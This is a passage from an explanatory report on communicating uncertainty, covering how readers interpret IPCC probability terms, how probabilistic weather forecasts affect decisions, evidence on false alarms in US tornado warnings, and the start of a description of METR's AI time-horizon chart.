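Volunteers who saw no numbers in the text interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Their median estimate for "very likely" was 86%, while the IPCC means more than 90%, and a quarter of them put it below 70%. The median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Nearly two-thirds ranked at least one pair of terms in the wrong order.

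The results for the low-probability terms may exaggerate the problem. The researchers rewrote four of the panel's sentences so that each term appeared equally often, and three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" ended up with a second negative. Volunteers read, for example, that it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Some of them probably lost track of which outcome they were rating.

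The dual format raised the share of best estimates inside the IPCC's ranges from 47% to 59%. The medians moved to 90% for "very likely", 70% for "likely", 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely".

Budescu's group repeated the test with a broader sample of Americans in 2012. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that in this test only 21% of estimates were inside the intended range when people saw the words alone. Adding a table of ranges made no difference (19%), while the dual format raised the share to 30%. The average estimates for "unlikely" and "likely" were only ten points apart, at 44% and 54%.

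The third study, in 2014, collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with access to the table or in the dual format. In every sample, people placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu reports the share of estimates that agreed with the guidelines.

| Term | Table available | Dual format |
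|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

The dual format also brought interpretations in different languages closer together, which matters for a body whose readers are governments all over the world.

### Why so many answers are still wrong

Averaged over the four terms, 40% of estimates fell in the right range with the dual format, compared with 27% with the table. Surprisingly, most estimates missed the range even when it was printed in front of the reader.

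Part of the reason is that the ranges are narrow. "Very likely" and "very unlikely" each span only ten points, so an answer of 88% for "very likely" counts as wrong, just as 40% does. Someone who clicked on the scale at random would be right about 10% of the time for each of these two terms and about a third of the time for each of the other two, or 22% overall. The dual format's 40% is clearly better than chance, but the Americans who saw only words in 2012 did no better than chance. The scale also ends at 0 and 100, so a reader who is unsure about "very likely" can guess far too low but not far too high, and this alone will pull the average towards the middle.

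Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave less moderate answers when they saw both ends of a range, as in "66–100%", than when they saw only "greater than 66%". The IPCC sentences in the 2014 study gave only one end of the range.

Answers in the 2012 and 2014 studies also varied with readers' politics and their beliefs about climate change, even though the question was what the authors meant. Someone who thinks climate scientists exaggerate can understand "very likely (greater than 90%)" perfectly and still enter 70%. This is not really a failure of communication, and no format will correct it.

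Finally, the event itself may be vague. The IPCC, for example, called a "large abrupt transition" in Atlantic Ocean circulation very unlikely, but readers could disagree about what counts as large or abrupt. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to give a probability only after defining the event clearly.

### Where to put the numbers

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the scale that US intelligence analysts use, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Its seven terms run from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly", and their ranges do not overlap. "Very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%, so an event with a 90% probability is too probable to be called "likely".

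The 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight statements from US intelligence reports. One was that the situation in Afghanistan would very likely continue to deteriorate. A quarter of the participants saw only the words. Of the others, some could click to open a table of numerical ranges, some could hover over a term to see its range, and some saw the range in brackets after the term.

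| Format | Best estimates inside the intended range |
|---|---|
| Words only | 59% |
| Table, one click away | 64% |
| Range appears on hovering | 65% |
| Range in brackets (dual format) | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who could open the table ever did, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. In the 2014 climate study, people opened the table about one time in eight. Such low use is a problem for the IPCC's usual practice. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) pointed out that the panel's summaries for policymakers explained the numbers in a footnote.

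Participants in this study did much better in every format than those in the climate studies, and it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the scale. Ranges that don't overlap are easier to understand. But the participants had all signed up to hear about a research project, so they were probably more interested than average. They were also probably less likely to have strong feelings about the statements than Americans are about climate change. The comparison between formats is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to the formats at random.

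### Whose dictionary?

An organisation can adopt the meanings that readers already give to probability terms instead of teaching them official ones. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built a dictionary this way from the 2014 study's US sample, who had said what the four terms meant to them in daily life. Each person's answers show how well a term fits each probability. Averaging the answers across people gives one curve per term, and the border between "likely" and "very likely" goes where their curves cross, at the probability that both terms fit equally well.

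The researchers then tested the new ranges on the British and Australian samples, which they had not used to create the ranges. About 40% of these participants' readings of the IPCC sentences fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. People use "very likely" and "very unlikely" much more loosely than the IPCC does.

Some of this gain comes from widening the ranges for the extreme terms, since readers' estimates are more likely to fall within a wider range even if they don't understand the sentence any better. The wider ranges would also leave scientists without a familiar phrase for probabilities above 90% or below 10%. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the ends of the scale, such as 0–5% or 0–1%, which matter especially to people who predict rare events for a living.

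A fixed definition can't give a probability word the same meaning in every setting, because people take the word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, notes that someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% will probably take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. Even weather forecasters who have learned the official numbers change their interpretation with the context.

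### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

The wording of a probability can also draw attention to reasons for or against an event. A sentence that begins "There is a small probability of a flood, because…" will probably continue with a reason to expect one, such as a nearby river. A sentence that begins "A flood is unlikely, because…" more naturally continues with a reason not to expect one. Psychologists call the first kind of phrase positive and the second negative, even when both stand for the same probability. Every term on the IPCC's list for probabilities below 33% is negative.

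*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments with 4,150 participants that tested what else the negative terms imply. In one, 481 UK residents saw either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Both groups put the probability at around 20%. But when they completed a forecast of sea-level rise from a graph of model results, 60% of the "unlikely" group chose an amount that no model had produced, compared with 11% of the other group. When a scientist in an imagined TV discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the other experts. That fell to 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility".

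A sea-level rise that no model predicts is unlikely, so choosing an amount outside the graph isn't a mistake. But when scientists describe something with a 20% chance as "unlikely", their readers may group it with things that will never happen. Preparations often matter most for severe events with about that probability.

Another experiment included numbers. Each person in a representative sample of 802 read one of four IPCC statements about global warming of 3 °C, then estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

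| Statement | Scientists thought to agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

The number had the same effect as the positive phrase. Rewording the sentence to say what was "likely" did not help, although Juanchich and colleagues found that the IPCC's sixth report used "likely" 26 times as often as "unlikely".

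The effect has limits. The four groups in this experiment were equally concerned about climate change. In a later experiment, the wording did not significantly change perceived agreement when the forecast warming was higher than people expected, and it hardly changed perceived agreement about winter rainfall.

Wording can also change decisions. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) put people in charge of evacuating an area in a computer game, and fewer of them evacuated when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". Positive wording can sway people too. Juanchich (2024) reports that 91% of people would recommend a medical treatment if it had "a possibility" of working, but only 58% would if it had "a 30–35% chance". A company selling the treatment could therefore win more recommendations by using the vaguer phrase. The IPCC's guidance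 is to consider giving both sides, such as the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, which is harder to abuse.

### What a 30% chance of rain means to people

Using a number instead of a word makes the probability clear, but people can still misunderstand which event it refers to. When the US Weather Service forecasts a 30% chance of rain, it means the chance of any measurable rain at a single spot. Some people think it means that rain will fall over 30% of the area, or for 30% of the time. Mylne quotes a 1980 study which concluded that people understand "30% chance" and are confused only about which event it describes.

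Misreading the percentage as a share of the day does more harm than misreading it as a share of the area. Someone who expects rain over 30% of the county, without knowing which 30%, still has about a 30% chance of getting wet and will make the same plans as someone who understood the forecast. But a person who expects rain for 30% of a 12-hour day thinks about three and a half hours of rain are certain, and will cancel a picnic.

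Surveys may also have overstated the confusion. Two psychologists, Juanchich and Sirota, argued in 2019 that earlier studies had worded the correct answer awkwardly. When it was worded as 30% of computer simulations predicting rain in the area, the vast majority chose it. An older experiment found that adding the chance of no rain helps people who still misread the forecast. "30% chance of rain, 70% chance of no rain" is hard to mistake for a statement about how long it will rain or over how much of the area.

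### Do probabilities improve decisions?

People can define a probability incorrectly and still use it well, so researchers have also studied how people use probabilities to make decisions. Mark Roulston ran experiments on this for the Met Office with economists at Exeter University. In the first, participants managed a road and decided each night whether to spread salt, knowing the cost of salting and the loss if an unsalted road froze. One group received a single forecast temperature and a general idea of how large forecast errors usually are. A second group also received the uncertainty for that particular night, and a third received the probability of freezing as well as everything the second group received.

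The second and third groups made more money than the first, and their profits varied less. But the third group did no better than the second, even though its members had everything they needed to apply the cost-loss rule, and few of them came close to the best possible result. People seem able to use information about uncertainty without being able to do the cost-loss calculation.

In the second experiment, participants earned a reward when they picked the more probable of two outcomes. Those who saw only a single-value forecast chose correctly 68.5% of the time, while those who also saw the uncertainty did so 85.2% of the time. Most of the gap came from questions where the answer depended on the uncertainty. In a made-up example, one town's forecast is 2 °C, give or take one degree, and another's is 3 °C, give or take six. People who see only "2 °C" and "3 °C" can't tell that frost is more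 probable in the second town. The result shows that ordinary students can use a range when they have one. In a follow-up, people without the extra information did slightly better on questions where the single value was enough to decide.

To reach a broader sample than students at one university, the Met Office commissioned an online game in which more than 8,000 players sold ice cream and had to decide when and where to go. Players who saw the probability of rain scored better than those who saw only a weather symbol, and a figure such as 40% worked better than a label such as "medium". When forecasters give no probability, people guess one, and they may guess badly. Players who saw only the rain symbol substantially overestimated the chance of rain.

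All of these were games with small stakes and clear rules, whereas a household deciding whether to flee a hurricane doesn't know its exact costs and losses. Mylne was also writing for a weather service that was about to base all its forecasts on probabilities, and drew heavily on research the service had paid for. But an independent systematic review by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, which Mylne relies on, identified 327 studies and also concluded that probabilities generally improve decisions if forecasters present them well.

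### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters often worry that people will stop believing them if they admit they are unsure. Ripberger's team reported that in nearly all the studies they reviewed, people given probabilities made better decisions, trusted the information more "and/or" understood it better. This is weaker evidence about trust than it appears, because the "and/or" means a study could count in favour without having measured trust.

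Studies disagree about how admitting uncertainty affects people's view of experts. Juanchich and colleagues cite several in which experts who admitted uncertainty seemed less competent, and others in which admitting it increased trust. One study that found more trust, on Covid-19 vaccines, helps to explain the conflict. Openness about the vaccines' drawbacks made people trust the communicator more but made them less willing to accept the vaccine. A government that wants people vaccinated quickly may count that as a failure, while a forecaster who needs lasting trust may see it as more of a success.

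How the forecaster admits uncertainty also matters. In the landslide game, people said the negative terms were more useful for making a decision, yet they trusted the positive terms more and, when a decision turned out badly, placed less blame on the people who had provided the information. The finding about blame is the most relevant to warnings, because much of the damage to trust comes after the event, when people look back at what the forecaster told them. Most experiments measure trust within minutes of a single message, so they can't show how it changes over a hundred forecasts.

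### The objection that numbers are too precise

Many professionals avoid numbers because they don't want to claim knowledge that they lack, and critics speak of an "illusion of rigor". When a research company interviewed members of the public for the Met Office, some did say that a figure like 73% suggested too much precision. But people also thought a percentage was the clearest way to express a probability, and they considered "high" and "likely" too subjective.

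Forecasters can choose how precise a number to give. "About 70%" is less precise than "73%", and "60–80%" is less precise still. Budescu and colleagues recommend matching the width of the range to the evidence, so that one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and a better-supported one "likely (80–90%)". In their experiment, when the printed range for "very likely" was half as wide, readers' own ranges were 11 percentage points wide instead of 23.

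That result also supports the critics. The researchers narrowed the ranges for the experiment without any new evidence, and readers believed them. An overconfident expert who prints a narrow range will mislead people more effectively than one who writes "likely". But a printed range can be checked against what happens, so an expert whose ranges are too narrow will eventually be found out, while "likely" fits almost any outcome. Fischhoff adds that decision-makers need to know how firm the science they rely on is, because otherwise their opponents may find its weak spots first.

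Even reluctant experts can get used to numbers. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes had analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit add a score out of ten to their probability terms, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". They resisted numbers at first, especially percentages, which they feared would look like scientific measurements. According to Barnes, they came to accept the scores and paid more attention to their own judgements as a result.

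AI safety reports often cover questions for which nobody can defend even a wide range. For such questions, Mastrandrea and colleagues told climate authors to describe the evidence and the agreement among experts, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement", and to explain what the outcome depends on, without giving a probability or a confidence level.

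## False alarms in tornado warnings

A standard US tornado warning doesn't give the probability of a tornado. When radar or a spotter's report suggests that a tornado has formed or soon will, a forecaster outlines the threatened area on a map and tells everyone inside it to take shelter immediately. No tornado follows in about three-quarters of cases.

Many forecasters fear the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to take shelter when later warnings come. Researchers can study this effect in real life because households in places like Alabama and Oklahoma get tornado warnings year after year. Studies using casualty records, telephone interviews and online surveys have produced conflicting results.

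### The record since 1986

*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) analyses the service's record from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes that had a warning before they touched down rose from 26% in 1986 to 72% in 2003, while the false alarm ratio slowly fell. Both scores could improve together because forecasters had become more skilful, most likely thanks to the Doppler radars the service installed in the 1990s.

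The pattern changed in 2012. The share of tornadoes with an advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to 53% in 2013 and 47% in 2014, and was still about half in 2016. The false alarm ratio also fell. Advance warnings came an average of 18.8 minutes ahead before 2012 and 15.6 minutes ahead afterward.

The tornadoes had hardly changed in strength or duration. But in May 2011 a tornado had killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, and the official reviews that followed called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia infer that forecasters began to demand more evidence before issuing a tornado warning. Severe thunderstorm warnings support this explanation, because nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms there and their scores barely changed in 2012. Tornado warnings also became shorter, typically 30 minutes instead of 45, which would have lowered detection somewhat even if forecasters had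 kept the same standard of evidence.

These figures count only warnings issued before a tornado formed. Until 2007 the official probability of detection also included warnings issued when the tornado was already on the ground. A service that always waited for the tornado to appear could have scored 100% on that measure without giving any advance notice.

### Why fewer false alarms mean more misses

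Brooks and Correia explain the trade-off with signal detection theory, a model of decisions based on imperfect evidence. The model treats forecasters as if they gave every suspicious storm a score for how strongly the evidence points to a tornado. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. Skill is how well the scores separate the groups, and better radar or better science improves it. Forecasters also choose a threshold, the score at which they issue a warning. Lowering the threshold reduces missed tornadoes but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Moving the threshold doesn't change skill.

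The table applies this model to 1,000 suspicious storms, 100 of which produce a tornado. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the averages are 1.2 standard deviations apart, within the range Brooks and Correia give for 2008–11.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning | 69 | 50 |
| Tornadoes without a warning | 31 | 50 |
| False alarms | 218 | 104 |
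| Probability of detection | 69% | 50% |
| False alarm ratio | 76% | 67% |

At the higher threshold, forecasters avoid 114 false alarms and miss 19 more tornadoes. The false alarm ratio falls by less than ten percentage points, while the probability of detection falls by almost twenty. Brooks and Correia found the same trade-off in real warnings, with detection falling two points for each point the false alarm ratio fell. Under the cost-loss rule, raising the threshold is worthwhile only if six false alarms do more harm than one missed tornado. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated these harms. The extra misses may do only modest harm, because the drop in detection after 2011 was mostly among the weakest tornadoes.

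Better skill can reduce false alarms without this penalty. Forecasters in Birmingham, Alabama, studied which rotating storms produce tornadoes and found, for example, that those storms tend to have cloud bases 2,300 to 2,600 feet above the ground. The National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011* compares the office's record before and after that month's deadly outbreak. The false alarm ratio fell from 83% to 58%, while the probability of detection stayed at 70.6% and the average lead time fell by nine seconds. The office went from issuing about 12 tornado warnings a month to fewer than four. The later period had only 94 tornadoes, so the true detection rate could have fallen by ten points or so and the figures still matched by chance, but a higher warning threshold alone would probably have reduced detection by far more.

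Official priorities have shifted. In fiscal 2005 NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, missed its target for tornado false alarms. It explained that detecting more tornadoes meant more false alarms, and that emergency managers and the media had called this "tolerable" in surveys. After the Joplin tornado, the Weather Service faced pressure to reduce false alarms. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (2025) reports that the service had met its false alarm ratio goal in nine of the previous 12 years, but had consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time.

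By October 2026 meteorologists were worrying about misses again. In *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, Gerard (2026) described colleagues' alarm that a storm near San Mateo, New Mexico, had no tornado warning even though radar had clearly shown debris in the air. Gerard did not think recent budget and staffing cuts were specifically to blame.

### Deaths and false alarms

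If false alarms make people ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people where false alarms are common. Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* with a regression on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. A one-standard-deviation higher false alarm ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. The estimates vary because they measured the local ratio over areas of different sizes and periods of different lengths, but the effect appeared with every measure. They also estimated that the decline in the national false alarm ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

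Warnings are meant to prevent deaths, so this is important evidence. But the regression doesn't include data on who heard a warning or what they did, and places with many false alarms also differ from other places in other ways. The US Southeast, for instance, has frequent weak, short-lived tornadoes, which are hard to predict, and many mobile homes, which offer little protection. The analysis accounted for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and the length of advance warning, but if it missed any relevant difference, some of the extra deaths may have had nothing to do with people ignoring warnings.

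### What people did when the warning came

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, measured behaviour more directly. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned households within about a month of each of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and completed 804 interviews. They then compared people's reported actions with the false alarm ratio in their county over three years.

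People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the false alarm ratio, the odds of acting (the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting) were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

Trainor and colleagues called this the first direct quantitative evidence of its kind and urged significant caution about it. Only 11% of the households they tried took part. More seriously, everyone interviewed about the same event had the same county ratio, so the 804 interviews amount to a comparison of 17 places. Those places included Riley County, Kansas, which had just had a violent tornado, and Denver, where the warning was a false alarm. If people sheltered more in Kansas, the storm itself may have been the reason.

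In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who believed the Weather Service issued many false alarms trusted it less, and that people who trusted it less were less inclined to act on future warnings. The same was true of people who thought it missed many tornadoes. A cry-wolf effect might plausibly work this way, but the causation could also run in the other direction, since someone who already distrusts the government may remember every warning that came to nothing. Participants were also responding to hypothetical warnings, and what people say they would do is an uncertain guide to what they will do in a real one.

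In 2016 a team at the University of Maryland surveyed residents of 12 southeastern states. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, combined four online surveys with a total of 4,162 respondents and matched their postcodes to county records. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken action before a past tornado. In both pairs of surveys, the estimate was that people were slightly more likely to report acting where the ratio was higher. The margins of error allow a fall of at most about 3% in the odds of acting for each ten-point rise in the ratio in one pair of surveys, and about 6% in the other. That is hard to reconcile with the 18% fall in Trainor and colleagues' interviews.

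The Maryland study is larger and covers many more counties, but it could miss a real effect. The average county had received fewer than 13 tornado warnings in five years, so luck strongly influenced its false alarm ratio. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. When a predictor contains so much random error, a regression tends to underestimate its effect. Respondents were also recalling tornadoes from unspecified dates, some of which may have been before the period covered by the ratio.

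Smaller studies have also produced mixed results. Lim and colleagues cite a survey of Nebraska undergraduates in which those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, and another study in which people's past experience of false alarms was almost unrelated to their plans to shelter. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect.

### Why people think false alarms are rare

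Respondents in the Maryland surveys rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100. The false alarm ratio in their counties averaged about 87%, and respondents' ratings did not correlate with their county's ratio. In the earlier telephone interviews, 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10.

Part of the gap between 39 and 87 arises because the two numbers measure different things. The question was how frequent false alarms were, on a scale from "never" to "certainly", not what share of warnings was false. Someone who gets two warnings a year, both false, can reasonably answer that false alarms are rare. Reporters could easily misread the gap as evidence that people believe warnings are twice as reliable as they are.

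People also have little chance to learn the true ratio. The Weather Service does not announce when a warning was false or actively publicise its yearly figures. People rely partly on trust instead. Trainor and colleagues found that those who trusted their local weather providers more reported fewer false alarms.

The public's definition of a false alarm also differs from the official one. The Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if nobody confirms a tornado inside the warned area during the warned period. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, such as a warning about a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning given without good reason, for example because a spotter was mistaken or someone lied. About 7% thought of a faulty siren or a test, and a few people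 insisted that there is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

Many official false alarms are close calls, in which the event nearly happened or happened nearby. Barnes and colleagues proposed in 2007 that forecasters should separate close calls from other false alarms instead of scoring every warning as right or wrong. Suppose a tornado touches down a mile outside the warned area. The warning counts as a false alarm and the tornado as a miss, but a family that sees the wrecked barns on the way to work will probably be glad of the warning. Conversely, if a tornado touches down in an empty field at the far end of the warned area, the warning counts as a hit, although most of the people who sheltered saw only rain.

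The share of warnings that are false alarms for one person may therefore be much higher or lower than the county's ratio, and any cry-wolf effect should depend on that person's experience. This may be why the official ratio predicts behaviour so inconsistently. It does not explain Trainor and colleagues' strangest result, which was that the official ratio predicted what people did but people's own impressions of false alarms did not. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without keeping count. It is at least as likely that the 17 places differed in some other way that affected behaviour.

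In the Maryland surveys, people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have taken action. The simplest explanation is that people who took shelter are more likely to remember that no tornado came than people who ignored the warning. After a false alarm, respondents felt more relief and gratitude than they did during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm made them more likely to follow future warnings, though 44% also said it made them more critical. Some people may have agreed with whatever statement they were shown, but the two answers are compatible, because a person can take warnings seriously and still check the radar.

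### An experiment with icy roads

None of these studies controlled how many false alarms people received. LeClerc and Joslyn controlled this in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), using a road-salting game much like the Met Office's. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 psychology students decided each night whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. By the cost-loss rule, they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

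Most students also received advice from a "decision aid". One group's aid recommended salting when the probability of freezing reached 20%, the correct threshold, and 64% of its recommendations were false alarms. The other groups' aids used a threshold of 10%, 30% or 40%. Half of the students with an aid also saw the probability of freezing.

The researchers compared how often students agreed with the advice to how often students who never saw it made the same choices. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference, and 1.10 means students agreed with it 10% more often than they would have by chance.

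| Threshold for advice | False alarm ratio | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students followed the advice less when the false alarm ratio was 68% than when it was 64%. LeClerc and Joslyn described this as the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and called false alarms a "subtle" contributor to people's failure to comply. Cutting the ratio from 64% to 60% did not improve compliance. Compliance was lower still at 53%, probably because the advice in that condition missed 11 of the 18 nights when the roads froze.

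Adding the probability to the correct advice raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. It also improved the students' decisions, lowering their average expected cost per night from about $1,050 to $991. The best possible strategy would have cost $920. Lowering the ratio to 60% without a probability saved only about $16 a night, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, the drop in compliance at 68% is ambiguous evidence of a cry-wolf effect. Salting pays only above a 20% chance of frost, so an aid that recommends it at 10% is giving bad advice, and students who ignored it on such nights were right. This may also be why the probability hardly raised compliance in that group, since students could see that the chance of frost was too low. The result applies most directly to a service that warns too readily, and less to one whose false alarms come from a well-chosen threshold. Students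 who lose a little play money to frost may also react differently from families threatened by a tornado.

### Warning fatigue

Warning fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings because there have been so many or they have lasted so long, whether or not the warnings were false. People often confuse it with the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make them doubt later warnings. If a town had 40 tornado warnings in a year and a tornado followed each one, its residents would have no reason to doubt the next warning, but they might be too exhausted to go down to the basement again. A single false warning can't cause fatigue, but it may make residents more sceptical of the next one.

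The effect of more warnings is hard to separate from the effect of more false alarms, because a service that warns more readily usually issues more of both. In the salting game, the aid with the highest false alarm ratio gave 56 recommendations instead of 45. Nine of the 11 extra recommendations were false alarms, so either the number of recommendations or their inaccuracy could have put students off.

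Lim and colleagues provide the most direct test for tornadoes, because their regression included both the county's false alarm ratio and its number of warnings. People in counties with more warnings were no less likely to have acted. Within the margins of error, ten additional warnings over five years could have lowered the odds of acting by at most about 2% in one pair of surveys and 7% in the other.

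This is good evidence against warning fatigue when people receive a tornado warning about once every five months, as southeastern Americans do. It provides little evidence about warnings that arrive every week, or about households that also get phone alerts for floods, heat and missing children.

Repeated false alarms can make people lose trust in an unreliable alarm. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington State where evacuation sirens had gone off repeatedly without any danger. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, and nobody else came. One resident would now check whether the alarm was real before evacuating, despite knowing that waiting was probably the wrong decision. This anecdote is convincing, but it describes a cry-wolf effect rather than fatigue, because residents had good reason to doubt a siren that kept sounding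 for nothing. A tornado warning that is right one time in four is still very informative, since the chance of a tornado on an ordinary afternoon is close to zero.

People can make that distinction only if somebody tells them why an alarm was false. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent, which can reduce scepticism and increase trust. After a false tornado warning, an agency could send a simple message the next morning saying that the storm was rotating strongly but the funnel never touched down.

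### Tiers of warning and the lessons of Joplin

A service can also rely less on a single threshold by issuing more than one level of alert. Like a hurricane watch, a tornado watch means only that the danger is possible. It covers a large area over the coming hours. People under a watch need only take simple precautions, such as keeping a phone charged and checking the forecast, so under the cost-loss rule a service can issue one at a much lower probability than an order to take shelter.

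Watches may help forecasters as well as the public. *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance* describes a study of strong tornadoes from 1982 to 1988. Forecasters had warned of 40% of the tornadoes inside a watch area and 20% of those outside. The study's author thought a watch put forecasters in the right frame of mind. But watches tend to cover the days with the most obvious danger, when tornadoes are easier to detect anyway.

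The Joplin tornado showed the limits of having only one level of warning. Residents had heard the same wording before many storms that did little or no damage, so they could not tell from it that this storm was exceptional. Paul and colleagues (2015) studied the response in Joplin and concluded that frequent false alarms may have slowed it. That is possible, but everyone in the city had received much the same warnings, so a study of Joplin alone can't show how people who had experienced fewer false alarms would have responded.

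In 2012 the Weather Service began testing impact-based warnings in Kansas and Missouri, and later extended them across the country. Most tornado warnings still have no special label. If forecasters have good evidence of a damaging tornado, they can mark the threat as "considerable". They use "catastrophic" only for a tornado emergency, when a confirmed and violent tornado is heading for a populated area. The labels let forecasters keep a low threshold for ordinary warnings and save the most alarming language for the few storms that justify it.

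Few researchers have tested whether the labels change what people do. National statistics can't isolate the labels' effect, because forecasters also raised their threshold and shortened their warnings in 2012. The Inspector General found that NOAA has no official way of tracking how many lives and how much property its tornado warnings save. The labels could do harm if people came to treat a warning without one as unimportant, though that hasn't been tested either.

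The labels describe expected damage and do not give the probability of a tornado. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which people saw either a plain outlined area, like the one in a current warning, or one of five versions with probabilities. The probabilities helped people understand how likely a tornado was and increased their trust. Colour-coding the areas led to several misunderstandings, so numbers alone may work better.

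### How large is the cry-wolf effect?

The evidence suggests that false alarms have a small effect on whether people take protective action, and possibly no effect. The largest credible estimate, from a study of 17 places, is that the odds of taking any protective action fall by about a fifth when the false alarm ratio rises by ten percentage points. The larger study found no fall. False alarms also matter little compared with everything else that affects people's behaviour. In both studies, the false alarm ratio and people's demographic characteristics together explained less than 20% of the variation in who took action.

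Even the larger estimate does not justify issuing fewer warnings to reduce false alarms. Suppose 70% of tornadoes have a warning and half the people warned take action, so 35% of people in a tornado's path are warned and act. Forecasters then raise their threshold for issuing warnings, which cuts the false alarm ratio by ten points. If the odds of acting improve as much as Trainor and colleagues' results suggest, 55% of people warned will act instead of 50%. But only about half of all tornadoes will now have a warning, so the share of people who are warned and act falls to about 28%. With the researchers' stronger result for sheltering, the share still falls to about 31%.

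This calculation counts every tornado equally, although most of the additional misses would be weak tornadoes that kill few people. The loss would be smaller if measured in lives, and might disappear. Simmons and Sutter, who found the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, estimated that false alarms and warning lead times affect casualties about equally. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

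## METR's time-horizon chart

Forecasters can usually find out within a day or so whether a tornado followed their warning, but nobody gets such a clear answer about what an AI model can do. Even so, much of the public argument about AI progress relies on one chart. METR plots each leading model as a dot, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon on the vertical axis. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons on the chart rise very steeply with release date.

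According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists have used the chart to argue that AI will soon be able to do most of what a skilled human can do. People worried about AI safety have used it as evidence of coming disaster, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. METR's tests do not directly measure how close such AI is, how likely a disaster is, or whether AI could replace a department.

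### From task to dot

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. The set it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no reliable human time for a task,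 it uses an estimate.

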